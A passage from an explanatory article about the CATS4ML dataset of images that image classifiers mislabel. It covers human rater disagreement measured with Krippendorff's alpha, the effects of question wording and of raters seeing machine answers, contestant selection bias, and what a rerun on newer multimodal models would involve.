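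Lau and colleagues, who also searched Open Images, did find errors on unlisted objects, because they knew the detector's classes and had labels for the real objects. Their confidence threshold of 0.8 also makes their collection better evidence about confident errors. But they left out objects that the detector missed, because such misses are common in crowded scenes. CATS4ML includes missed objects, which make up nearly all the errors for birds.

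Some errors fit none of the three kinds. A painting of a sparrow can show a familiar bird from a familiar angle, but it is hard to decide whether a painting of a bird counts as a bird. Artistic depictions and ambiguous labels are uncommon in the table of reasons, partly because the table leaves out the 4,104 ambiguous pairs.

### When people disagree about a bird

For 2,039 pairs, or 19 per cent of the set (the paper gives 21.5), the most common answer from the first group of raters was "unable to tell". Some labels depend on facts that the photograph does not show, such as whether a festive meal is for Thanksgiving or whether a person in a white coat is a physician.

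More than half of the bird pairs were ambiguous, even though "bird" seems a much easier label. Raters disagreed or were unsure about paintings of birds, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. They could presumably see what the pictures showed, but they had to decide what counted as a bird without being told.

Parrish and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares actual disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

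alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For example, alpha is 0.47 if two raters disagree 32 per cent of the time when chance would make them disagree 60 per cent of the time. The first question in the study had this alpha, which is low for a task that sounds so simple. But the contestants had searched for confusing pictures, so ordinary photographs should produce more agreement.

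Raters' answers differed somewhat by country. For one drawing, 92 per cent of the American raters answered "bird", while 86 per cent of the Indian raters were unsure. Alpha was 0.57 among Indian raters and 0.38 among Canadian ones. The Canadian figure comes from only five people, so it is weak evidence about Canadians in general.

The form of the question mattered more. The first raters said whether the label applied, while the second group said whether the machine was right. The researchers converted the second group's answers into judgments of whether the label applied, then compared the two groups' majority answers.

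| First question | Second question: yes | Second question: no | Second question: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,714 | 6 | 464 |
| No | 9 | 845 | 614 |
| Ambiguous | 1,561 | 325 | 1,787 |

The majority changed for 35.8 per cent of the pairs. More than half of these changes were from ambiguous to yes, and only 15 pairs switched between yes and no.

The tasks differed in more than their wording. The second group were different people, none of them Canadian, and they had written guidelines. They had also seen a machine's answer, which may have swayed them. For one picture, 74 per cent of the first group said there was no canoe, while 71 per cent of the second group agreed with the machine's answer, "canoe". But raters did not always follow the machine. Parrish and colleagues (2023) describe a picture for which the machine's answer was that it did not show a bird. Most of the first group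 had been unsure, but 93 per cent of the second group said it did show one.

Agreement in the second task was lower, with an alpha of 0.20. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.47, because the researchers had selected the 8,326 pairs partly for disagreement.

These effects also influence the counts of model errors. The researchers combined the answers to both questions to decide which pairs were clear, so the answer key for the six models comes partly from people who had seen a machine's answer. If seeing that answer made raters more likely to agree with it, the study undercounts the models' errors.

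Parrish and colleagues conclude that no labelling task has a single "gold standard" and recommend that developers measure disagreement. This is convincing for Thanksgiving dinners and roast chickens, but less so for chopsticks, where people reached a clear verdict on 810 of 877 pairs.

### Ten contestants and one family of models

The ten contestants supplied an average of more than 1,000 unique pairs each. A contestant who discovered that models miss birds in paintings could submit hundreds of such pictures, much as workers in *Beat the Machine* could repeat a trick that paid. The percentage for each reason therefore partly reflects what the contestants chose to look for, and is not an estimate of how often that reason causes errors in ordinary use.

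The contestants also chose their own labels, and 26 per cent of the pairs are about birds. Parrish and colleagues suggest this is because Open Images contains many birds, they are easy to browse for, and the contestants knew many ways a bird can appear. "Teacher", "graduation" and "nurse" have fewer than 60 pairs each, too few to say much about how models handle them.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the set on models from 2025 or 2026. A rerun would be fairly easy, since the original pairs are public, with a summary of five human answers for each. Researchers could put the same yes-or-no question to a multimodal model and record the probability of each answer, which would supply the confidence figures that the original study lacks. Newer models would probably get many of the 710 pairs right, since scores on other difficult image sets have risen greatly since InceptionV2. Researchers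 would also have to consider whether the pictures and their labels were in a new model's training data, because both have been on the web for years.
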